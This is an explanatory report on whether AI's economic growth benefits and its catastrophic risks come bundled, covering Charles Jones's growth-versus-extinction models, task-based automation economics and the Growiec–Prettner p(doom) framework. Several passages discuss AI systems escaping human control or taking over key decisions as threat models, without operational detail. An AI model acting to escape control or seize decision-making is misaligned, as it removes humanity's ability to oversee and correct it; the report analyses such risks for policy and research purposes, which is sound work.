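# Whether AI's growth benefits and catastrophic risks are bundled together

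## The choice between AI's benefits and its dangers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people would otherwise do with their minds, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Some economists and many AI developers expect more capable AI to raise incomes faster than any earlier technology did and to speed up the search for cures. Some of the same people warn that it could kill a large part of humanity or escape human control. The bundling claim is that nobody can have AI's largest benefits without accepting its catastrophic risks.

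If AI's growth benefits and catastrophic risks are bundled together, a society can't refuse the risks without giving up the benefits. It can only decide how much danger to accept in exchange for growth and cures. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has modelled that decision as a trade of faster growth against a yearly chance of extinction. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes the model for general readers. If the benefits and risks are separable, this trade misdescribes the choice, because a country could turn down the dangerous kind of AI and still have most of the cures from other kinds.

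The claim that AI's growth benefits and catastrophic risks are bundled together depends on two premises. The first is that the largest benefits require a particular kind of system, usually one that is very capable, competent at nearly everything and able to act by itself. A biologist who expects cures to come from specialised programs would dispute this. The second is that such a system stays dangerous whatever its makers do. An engineer who hopes to remove its knowledge of weapons would dispute that. The claim could also hold for some benefits, such as economic growth of 10 percent a year, and fail for others, such as cancer drugs.

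AI's benefits and dangers could also be bundled in practice, if engineers were able to separate them but companies and states would not wait. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. Quartz interpreted its thesis as being that AI's rewards are too great for any competitor to slow down, however large the risks.

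### Kinds of AI system

Narrow AI means a system for one domain or task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, gives chess programs and web search ranking as examples. Email spam filters are also narrow AI. General AI means a system that is competent at most cognitive tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing data. A familiar example is a chatbot like ChatGPT, which can explain a tenancy agreement, plan a week's meals and find an error in a spreadsheet. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a general system at or above the human level, though writers use different thresholds.

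The line between narrow and general AI is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt it to many jobs. But it cannot draft a contract or break into a computer network. It counts as narrow for the question of bundling, because the open issue is whether programs confined to a domain like biology can deliver large benefits.

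Besides breadth, AI systems differ in whether they act themselves or leave the acting to people. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with little human approval of individual steps. An agent asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon on a fixed budget compares flights, books one, pays for it and enters the dates in a calendar. Tool AI informs or assists people, who still make the decisions and take the actions. A navigation app, for example, proposes a route, which the driver is free to ignore.

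Both tools and agents can be narrow or general. A self-driving taxi is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool. A tool can also easily become an agent. If the chatbot is given a web browser, a credit card and permission to use them, it becomes an agent, even though the underlying model is the same. Whether a system counts as a tool therefore depends on what the software can access and is allowed to do, as well as on the software itself. This makes it harder to permit tools while forbidding agents.

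As of December 2026, the leading AI systems are general and increasingly work as agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half its attempts. Time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

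The systems do less well where the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Ordinary work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap matters for how soon the gains and the dangers arrive, but it does not make the systems less general.

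### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. Existential risk is narrower and covers only extinction and the irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. Fraud, faked images and lost jobs are real harms, but on their own they are well below the scale of either.

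One source of catastrophic risk is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The standard worry is that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones gives the example of a virus deadlier than Ebola that takes three months to produce symptoms, and adds that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them. A general AI system that could guide its user through making such a virus would give many more people access to a weapon that dangerous.

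Loss of control does not require a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about this problem: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. However, their evidence ended in December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour. METR's more recent measurements are a good reason to revisit that judgement.

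Accidents are a more familiar kind of failure. For example, an AI system that helps run a power grid might do the wrong thing when it meets conditions unlike any in its training. People can still switch the system off, unlike after a loss of control, but agents act quickly and there may be no time to step in. Most accidents would be local, but one could become catastrophic if many critical services relied on the same faulty system.

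The slowest danger is that people hand over so many decisions that they no longer steer the institutions around them, even if no system ever disobeys an instruction. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. It can happen with tools as well as agents, because people tend to accept a machine's advice without much scrutiny. So a policy of building only tools would do a lot to prevent sudden loss of control, but much less to prevent misuse or over-reliance.

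### The size of the promised gains

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years and multiplying roughly twentyfold over the whole period. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this rate has been remarkably stable. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time without visibly changing it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, raises the possibility that the economy needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. AI could be another invention that sustains this rate without raising it.

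Forecasts of growth with AI range from barely above this baseline to many times it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published estimates for the world economy. The lowest adds 0.12 percentage points a year for a decade. The highest comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the 2020s. Ojha reports in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that Amodei considers sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent plausible. In the fastest scenario from Jones and a co-author, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor thinks even that is too low and expects at least 30 percent.

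Most economists expect nothing of the kind. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast was for the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even on that assumption their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent, though with a wide margin: their 80 percent range ran from 1 to 7 percent. (These figures are for total output, which also grows with population, so growth per person would be a little lower.)

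A few percentage points a year make an enormous difference once they compound.

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to double | Size after 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | US income per person since the 1870s (Jones) | 35 | 2.2 times |
| 3.5% | Economists' median for 2050 if AI progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | 20 | 4 times |
| 10% | The low end of Amodei's range (Ojha) | 7 | 45 times |
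| 30% | Aschenbrenner's suggestion (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*) | under 3 | 36,000 times |

The figures in the last column are calculated, and Aschenbrenner does not predict 30 percent growth for 40 years. For the 10 percent case, SIEPR reports a rise of more than 50-fold, which matches continuous compounding.

How much the bundling claim matters depends on which growth forecast is right. If the surveyed economists are right, a society that refused the riskiest systems would give up perhaps one percentage point of growth a year, which is a lot of money over a lifetime but would hardly transform society. Refusal looks ruinously expensive only under the forecasts of 10 percent and above, which generally assume that machines replace human labour on a very large scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes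 that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating to many times today's rate, if AI lets capital substitute for labour. It also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who examined the data for signs of this acceleration and concluded that growth of 20 percent a year was a century or more away.

AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, a benefit that income leaves out. Conversable Economist suggests that such gains could matter more to human well-being than AI's effect on total growth. They could also come from quite different systems than those that drive growth.

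### The disagreement and what would settle it

Some people think that AI's gains and dangers have a single source. Jones, for instance, suspects that a world in which AI greatly raises growth may also be one in which the existential risks are real, and told SIEPR, "Maybe those two things go together." Others, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre, think that safer systems can supply most of the gains. His *Keep the Future Human* proposes building tool AI and holding back systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

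The examples usually given for each position do not establish it. Bengio and colleagues observe that systems that write working code also help to create malware. This clearly shows that one ability can have two uses, but not whether curing Alzheimer's disease requires a system that can write malware. In his endorsement of Aguirre's essay, Russell states that people can get the enormous benefits of AGI without building it. That is the point in dispute, and it needs evidence from economics and from what actual systems have done.

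Jones argues that large economic gains must wait until machines can do the vast majority of tasks, because the tasks they can't do limit the gains from the tasks they can. Harm doesn't require such broad automation, since a bad actor could do great damage by using one system with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If that is right, the dangers may arrive well before most of the growth that is supposed to compensate for them.

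How far the bundling claim holds depends on the answers to several questions. Does the link between growth and extinction risk in an economic model follow from the economics, or did the modeller assume it? Does growth of 10 percent or more require machines to do nearly every task, or would automating research be enough? Medicine may differ from the rest of the economy. Can specialised programs find the cures, or does medical progress also depend on general systems? How much would society gain from AI that makes workers more productive at tasks they still do?

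Other questions concern the systems themselves. Would people still make decisions themselves when an agent is faster and cheaper than a tool? Can engineers build a highly capable system without goals? If general capability produces both the gains and the dangers, does removing a dangerous ability also remove useful ones? Narrow systems and tools also carry risks, some of which may be catastrophic.

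The remaining questions are about policy. How successful were governments' past attempts to keep a technology's benefits while suppressing its worst uses? If AI's developers slowed down, how much safer would the extra time make AI, and how much would the delay harm people who are ill now?

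## What bundling means in an economic model

Jones's model of growth against extinction contains a single decision, which is how long to run AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set it out as a working paper, and the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a year later. Each year of AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is exp(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity is still alive is exp(-δT). (Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. It is the formula for continuous compounding.)

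Jones leaves out timing. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. So T is closer to a quantity of AI than to a length of time.

### When to stop

One more year of AI makes people g percent richer if they survive, but they lose everything with probability δ. To compare the two, Jones uses v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. A typical American figure for that value is about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6 today. An extra year of AI then brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ times v. It is worth having as long as v is below g/δ, and the best point to stop is when v equals g/δ.

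Calculus gives the same rule. Society maximises exp(-δT) × u(c), the chance of survival times the well-being u that people get from consumption c. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives u(c)/(u'(c)c) = g/δ, where the left-hand side is the definition of v. Population size and the rate at which people discount the future multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

Society stops at some point because v rises as people get richer. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, so a year of life is worth more dollars. How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is set to 1, then v = 6 + ln c, and doubling today's consumption raises v only from 6 to 6.7. When γ is 2, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows, and v = 7c - 1. Doubling today's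 consumption then raises v from 6 to 13.

Jones tries g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent, so society should run the AI until v reaches g/δ = 10. With log utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, society stops after 4.5 years, when it is 57 percent richer and has accepted a 4 percent risk. With risk aversion of 3, it stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 percent risk. If δ is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should not use the AI even with log utility. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up", so the numbers are useful mainly for seeing what the answer depends on.

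They also suggest that people will disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to the technology. Someone on a low income has a lower v, and so more reason to gamble. SIEPR reports that Jones worries the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

A second version of the model puts time back in. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, and society decides once whether to adopt AI, at a one-time risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk is 35 percent close to log utility, 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when γ is 3. Replacing the 10 percent growth with an immediate jump to infinite consumption only raises the last two figures to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because of the ceiling on well-being. (If AI also lengthens lives, people should accept far more risk.)

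### Where the bundle comes in

In the simple model, T drives both growth and risk. Eliminating T gives the chance of survival as a function of consumption, c raised to the power -δ/g. With Jones's main numbers the exponent is -0.1, so each doubling of consumption brings a 6.7 percent chance of extinction. Society can choose any point on this curve, but in the model it can't raise consumption without lowering its chance of survival.

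The curve linking growth to extinction risk comes from Jones's assumption that society has one technology and controls only how much of it to use, not from the economics. The second version also ties the two together, since society either adopts AI with both its growth and its risk or gets neither. Both versions address how much AI to adopt. They can't be evidence that growth and risk are inseparable, because Jones assumed that they come together.

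He makes this assumption because he suspects that the largest gains and the existential risks occur in the same possible futures. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which future to expect. The model depends on the stronger claim that, within a given future, nobody can have the growth without the risk.

In Jones's earlier model, one choice set both growth and risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) instead takes growth from AI as given and lets society spend money on making AI safer. Without that spending, the chance of extinction in the model is 1 percent over the coming decade. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of this risk. If φ were 1, a society that spent enough could keep the growth and remove nearly all the risk, and if φ were 0, no amount of spending could separate the two. The value of φ is also an assumption. Jones uses 0.5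 as his baseline, which makes the best level of spending 15.8 percent of GDP, and he also tries the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Four things "bundled" can mean

Correlation across possible worlds, which is Jones's reason, is the loosest kind of bundle. If AI research stalls next year, there will be few new cures and not much danger. If it instead leads to machines that are better at science than any person, the gains and the dangers could both be very large. Somebody who doesn't know which future is coming should therefore expect the two to turn up together. But even in the second future, the cures might come from a program that only designs drugs, while the danger comes from a general agent that a different company built. A government could then ban the agent and keep the cures. This kind of correlation doesn't stop a policy from separating the two, but it does mean that such a policy matters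 most if AI turns out to be powerful.

The bundle is tighter if the same system produces both the benefits and the risks. A company might train one model on nearly everything ever written, and that model might be able to plan a hospital's clinical trials and also explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Banning the model would mean losing its help with the trials. But these are different abilities, and the model has both only because the company trained it for everything. Engineers could try to remove its knowledge of virology, or train a separate model for the trials. Separating the benefits from the risks remains possible as a policy if either approach works well enough, though the replacement may be worse or more expensive.

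Sometimes the gain and the danger come from the same ability, as in Jones's example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. An AI that can find every flaw in a virology laboratory's software can help the laboratory repair them or help an intruder get in. Engineers therefore can't design out the danger while keeping the benefits that need this ability, but it may still be possible to control who uses the system and for what. Such control may help a lot against misuse, but much less against the risk that the system itself will escape control. Benefits that don't need the ability, such as those of AlphaFold, don't have this problem.

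Finally, competition alone can keep growth and risk bundled. In the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), the transcript of a talk, Jones describes how the people who run the leading AI companies reason. Each worries about safety and considers stopping, but decides to race because the others would carry on regardless. Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He thinks the companies would agree to slow down if each could verify that the others were doing the same. In a race like this, a policy to separate the benefits from the risks will probably fail if one company or country adopts it alone, but it could still work if all the rivals adopt it together.

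These kinds of bundling need different evidence. Evidence that high-growth futures are dangerous shows only a correlation. More of it would not show that the growth requires the dangerous ability, and neither would evidence that companies are racing.

### An argument for the bundle

Some economists argue for a tighter bundle than Jones's. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revised version of a paper from 2025, lay out the future as a series of forks. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity.) Transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p2. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the outset with probability p3. If they don't,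 there is still a probability p4 that the AI can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. The chance of doom is the sum of the two bad paths:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 - p3) × p4

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives 19 percent.

Each fork also affects growth. If transformative AI never arrives, narrow AI adds a small to moderate amount to growth, which Growiec and Prettner call "more of the same". If it arrives and people stay in charge, growth is faster but doesn't explode. Explosive growth happens only after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold up everything else. On this account, handing over decisions creates both the largest gains and the danger. This is a real argument for bundling, but it depends on the claim that human decision-makers are a bottleneck no economy can work around.

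However, the argument covers less than it may seem to. Growiec and Prettner include a middle branch in which AI is powerful, people keep control, growth is higher than today, and AI poses no existential risk through takeover. They leave out misuse and accidents, which would add some risk. This branch partly separates growth from risk, but their welfare calculations omit it and give every future without a takeover the same 1.75 percent growth, based on historical data. A society that compares 30 percent growth under AI rule with 1.75 percent under human rule again faces Jones's single choice.

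Growiec and Prettner's main result is that society should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent in exchange for 30 percent growth, assuming risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent a year. This threshold is surprisingly low next to Jones's, given that the growth on offer is three times as fast. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on life. The thresholds that Growiec and Prettner publish imply that a year of life in their model is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the maximum acceptable risk would be about 16 percent (the author's own calculation). The 0.28 percent is therefore very sensitive to the value they put on life, and reflects that value far more than anything about AI.

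They also try a version in which the risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, whatever society does. In that version, with risk aversion of 1.5, society should never build transformative AI. The bundle is again an assumption of the model, and a stricter one than in Jones's, because getting richer under AI itself raises the risk.

### Adding a safer option

Tom Houlden's 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The AI Dilemma*, took a step toward testing how Jones's answer changes if society has a second technology to choose from. Houlden let the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever AI is off, and spread the risk over time. In one case, the best period for running AI fell from 37 years to 15. In another, society went from using AI to not using it at all.

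The next example adds a narrow kind of AI with a small risk of its own. The calculation was made for this report, and the numbers for narrow AI are invented for illustration. General AI keeps Jones's 10 percent growth and 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Narrow AI gives 4 percent growth and a 0.1 percent yearly risk.

Jones's static version ignores how long growth takes, so the better option is always the one with more growth per unit of risk, meaning the higher g/δ. This ratio is 40 for narrow AI and 10 for general AI. A society with risk aversion of 2 would use narrow AI alone until v reached 40, which takes 44 years. It would end up 5.9 times as rich at a total risk of 4.3 percent, about the same risk that Jones's society runs to become 57 percent richer. But narrow AI would still be the better option if it were ten times slower and ten times safer, and society had to wait 440 years.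 The static version clearly favors slow options too much, because people want to be alive for the benefits.

Suppose that in each of ten years, society can use narrow AI, general AI or neither. After that, people live on the level of consumption reached by the end of the ten years. Using general AI instead of narrow AI for a year adds 6 percentage points of growth and 0.9 percentage points of risk, so general AI is the better choice if v is below 6/0.9, or about 6.7. In Jones's model, where the alternative to general AI was no AI, the threshold was 10.

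When risk aversion is 2, ten years of narrow AI multiply consumption by 1.49, which brings v to 7 × 1.49 - 1 = 9.4. This is well above 6.7, so society doesn't use general AI at all, and its total risk is 1 percent. Without the narrow option, it would have chosen consumption of 1.57 at a risk of 4 percent. The narrow option therefore lowers its eventual income by about 5 percent and its risk by more than three quarters.

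If narrow AI delivers growth of only 1 percent at the same 0.1 percent risk, the threshold rises to 9/0.9 = 10, while v reaches just 6.7 after ten years of narrow AI. Society therefore again uses general AI, for about 3.9 years. It ends up with exactly the same consumption and risk as it had without the narrow option, because narrow AI's growth and risk are each one-tenth of general AI's 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk.

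Less cautious people use some general AI even when narrow growth is 4 percent. With log utility, ten years of narrow AI raises v only to 6.4, below the threshold of 6.7, so they use general AI for about 4.4 years. The narrow option still halves the total risk.

| Risk aversion | Growth from narrow AI | Years of general AI, out of 10 | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
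| 2 | No narrow option | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 0 | 1.49 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.9 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 1 (log utility) | No narrow option | 10 | 2.72 | 9.5% |
| 1 (log utility) | 4% | 4.4 | 1.95 | 4.9% |

The ten-year window is arbitrary, but the result for the cautious society doesn't depend much on it. With 4 percent growth from narrow AI, that society rejects general AI in any window longer than about 2.3 years. Its choice also stays the same if the economy can grow by 2 percent a year at no risk when both kinds of AI are off. The assumed risk of narrow AI matters more. If that risk were above 0.4 percent a year, narrow AI would yield less growth per unit of risk than general AI, and society would have no reason to use it.

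Whether a society gives up general AI for safer narrow AI depends mostly on how much growth narrow AI delivers. If narrow AI carries a tenth of the risk, a society with risk aversion of 2 gives up general AI once narrow AI delivers growth of about 2.7 percent a year, and a society with log utility does so at about 4.2 percent. These thresholds are a little over a quarter and a little over two fifths of the growth general AI offers. Jones's models contain no estimate of how much growth narrow AI could deliver. Growiec and Prettner expect it to give a small to moderate boost, which might bring total growth to 2 or 3 percent. That is close to the first threshold and well below the second.

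## Whether the largest growth effects require automating nearly every task

How much growth narrow AI could deliver depends on what happens to an economy whose machines are excellent at some tasks and useless at others. Economists study this with task models, in which producing any good or service takes many different tasks, and either people or machines can do each one.

The most important number in a task model is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is a weak link that production can't do without. A restaurant with a thousand cooks and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can manage. In Jones's example from research, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

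Total output Y is

Y = (Y₁^((σ-1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ-1)/σ) + ...)^(σ/(σ-1))

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, this becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Two units of each task make one unit of output. Raising the first task to 20 units makes 1.8 units of output, and raising it to infinity makes 2. An unlimited supply of one task only doubles output, because the other task now sets the limit.

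### What unlimited software is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the value of automating some tasks perfectly. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and that nothing else changes. Each group of tasks contributes to the sum in brackets in proportion to its share of costs. Because the exponent (σ-1)/σ is negative, the contribution of the unlimited tasks shrinks to zero, which leaves a fraction 1-s of the original sum. Applying the outer exponent gives the factor by which output rises:

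(1/(1-s))^(σ/(1-σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 18 or 19 percent if σ is 0.3, by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and to more than triple its current level if σ is 0.75.

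These are all one-time gains. If the 50 percent gain took a decade to arrive, it would add 4 or 5 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards.

### The last five percent

If machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks but never learn the rest, the same formula implies that output rises 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3 and 20-fold with σ at 0.5. After that, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's figure for this rate, 0.5 percent a year, is a guess, but a rate much above today's growth seems unlikely. They suggest that tasks such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night may need people for decades. The people who do such work would eventually earn nearly all the income, because their time would be the only thing still scarce.

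If machines can also do the last 5 percent of tasks, growth explodes. Output then depends on machines alone, and the economy can use it to build more and better machines, with no slow-growing input to hold growth back. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Whether growth then explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds back into research and then into more automation.

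In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Whether some tasks will always need people makes almost no difference for the first 75 years.

In the other simulation, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though "infinite" here only means that growth accelerates beyond what the model can describe. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. In newer figures that Jones presented in May 2026,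 the slow case has income 15 percent above trend in 2060, and the fast case has the 13 percent growth already mentioned.

The two simulations differ mainly in how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. In American business, machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the computer industry about 4 percent. For the intermediate case, Jones and Tonetti derive a rough test of whether growth eventually explodes:

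(0.5% + automation rate/(1-σ)) / 3% > 1

Here 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve and 3 percent is the initial growth rate of total output. With σ at 0.3, the automation rate has to exceed 1.75 percent for growth to explode in the long run. That threshold is almost exactly the historical rate, so we can't tell from past data whether growth will explode, since a small error in the measured rate would change the answer.

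The measurement is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They call this step "heroic". If the true automation rate in business were half their figure, the estimated lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### The dispute over σ

Jones and Tonetti have used several values of σ. Their January 2026 slides use 0.5 and the March version of the paper uses 0.3, while Bayesian Investor cites 0.2 from a newer version. Conversable Economist, citing Jones's summer 2026 essay, reports that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent even if that labour made up half of all inputs. The formula gives the same figure at σ = 0.2.

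Other economists generally use higher values. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of growth from AI set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. The paper uses 0.61, taken from the research group Epoch AI's automation model, GATE, and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. These values come largely from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from such studies.

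Jones and Tonetti think these studies overstate σ. When wages rise, firms change the mix of tasks they carry out and also automate some tasks. The studies count both responses, but σ covers only the first. This is a good reason to choose a value below the published estimates, though how far below is unclear. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen. The decline is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it is consistent with both 0.3 and 0.6.

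Even a correct estimate of σ might not hold for very large changes. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to an optimistic estimate of AI's growth effects, points out that production has several stages, each with its own elasticity. As remote work becomes abundant, the stages that are hardest to substitute come to dominate, and the economy behaves as though σ had fallen.

The table shows how many times larger output becomes when machines are infinitely productive at different shares of the economy.

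| σ | Source of the value | Software (2% of costs) | All cognitive work (one third) | 95% of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Newer version of the paper, cited by Bayesian Investor | 1.005 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 1.009 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.61 | GATE, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.03 | 1.9 | 110 |
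| 0.75 | Upper part of the range cited by Erdil and Besiroglu | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

The value of σ has little effect on the gains from automating software but a very large effect on the gains from near-total automation. It matters less over the next few decades than one might infer from the table. When Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3, the projected income gain for 2060 in their slow simulation fell from 19 to 13 percent.

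### Arguments for faster growth

The formula leaves out what happens to the people and equipment that automation frees. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks. If machines do 90 percent of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many inputs as before, and with σ at 0.5 output rises 100-fold instead of 10-fold. Even with σ at 0.3, the gain is 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. This is the best case, because a redundant programmer can't become an electrician overnight. But some of that movement would certainly happen, so the formula understates the long-run gain. (The simulations do let workers move.)

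A one-time gain of this size could still count as explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, and a 100-fold rise meets that standard if it takes less than about 17 years. But they rely on this argument less than on their others. Nobody knows what fraction of tasks AI will be unable to automate, and the gain could be spread over many decades. Machines also have finite productivity. If AI multiplied the inputs to every task by no more than ten, output could rise at most tenfold.

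Their other two arguments assume AI that can substitute for human workers generally. A country could double its stock of AI workers by investing more, which it can't do with human workers. In one calculation, an AI worker costs $15,000 in computing hardware and electricity, and growth exceeds 30 percent a year if society invests a fifth of its income. That cost depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

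The remaining argument also counts the effect of research on growth. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, and if more researchers also produce better technology, output more than doubles. Some of the extra output then pays for more AI workers. This loop slows as ideas get harder to find, but by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures it does not stop. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

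Trammell and Korinek's literature review also finds that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did the research. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can, and ask whether the complexity of those tasks has an upper limit. They find that if it does, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse. If there is no limit and automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for people.

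*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing explosive growth without near-total automation. In their simulation, explosive growth requires full automation of software research but only 5 percent automation elsewhere. That result depends on how far research can accelerate on its own.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti also object to how their model treats the hardest tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that ideas in the model improve every task at once, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back. If every hospital is short of nurses, for example, a robot that can do a nurse's work would be extremely valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers some theoretical support. In its model, automation spreads to every task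 in the limit even when σ is below 1, because machines improve quickly enough at the next task to be automated.

Bayesian Investor goes further and says that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. On this view, the main disagreement is about when robots will match a typical person at general physical work, which Bayesian Investor expects around 2030. Limits such as energy would probably constrain growth only later. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's model end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI.

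These objections make a strong case against extrapolating the historical automation rate, but they don't show that machines will be able to do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy with unlimited computing power and one essential physical task that no machine can do at any price. People remain necessary in that economy, however much its software improves.

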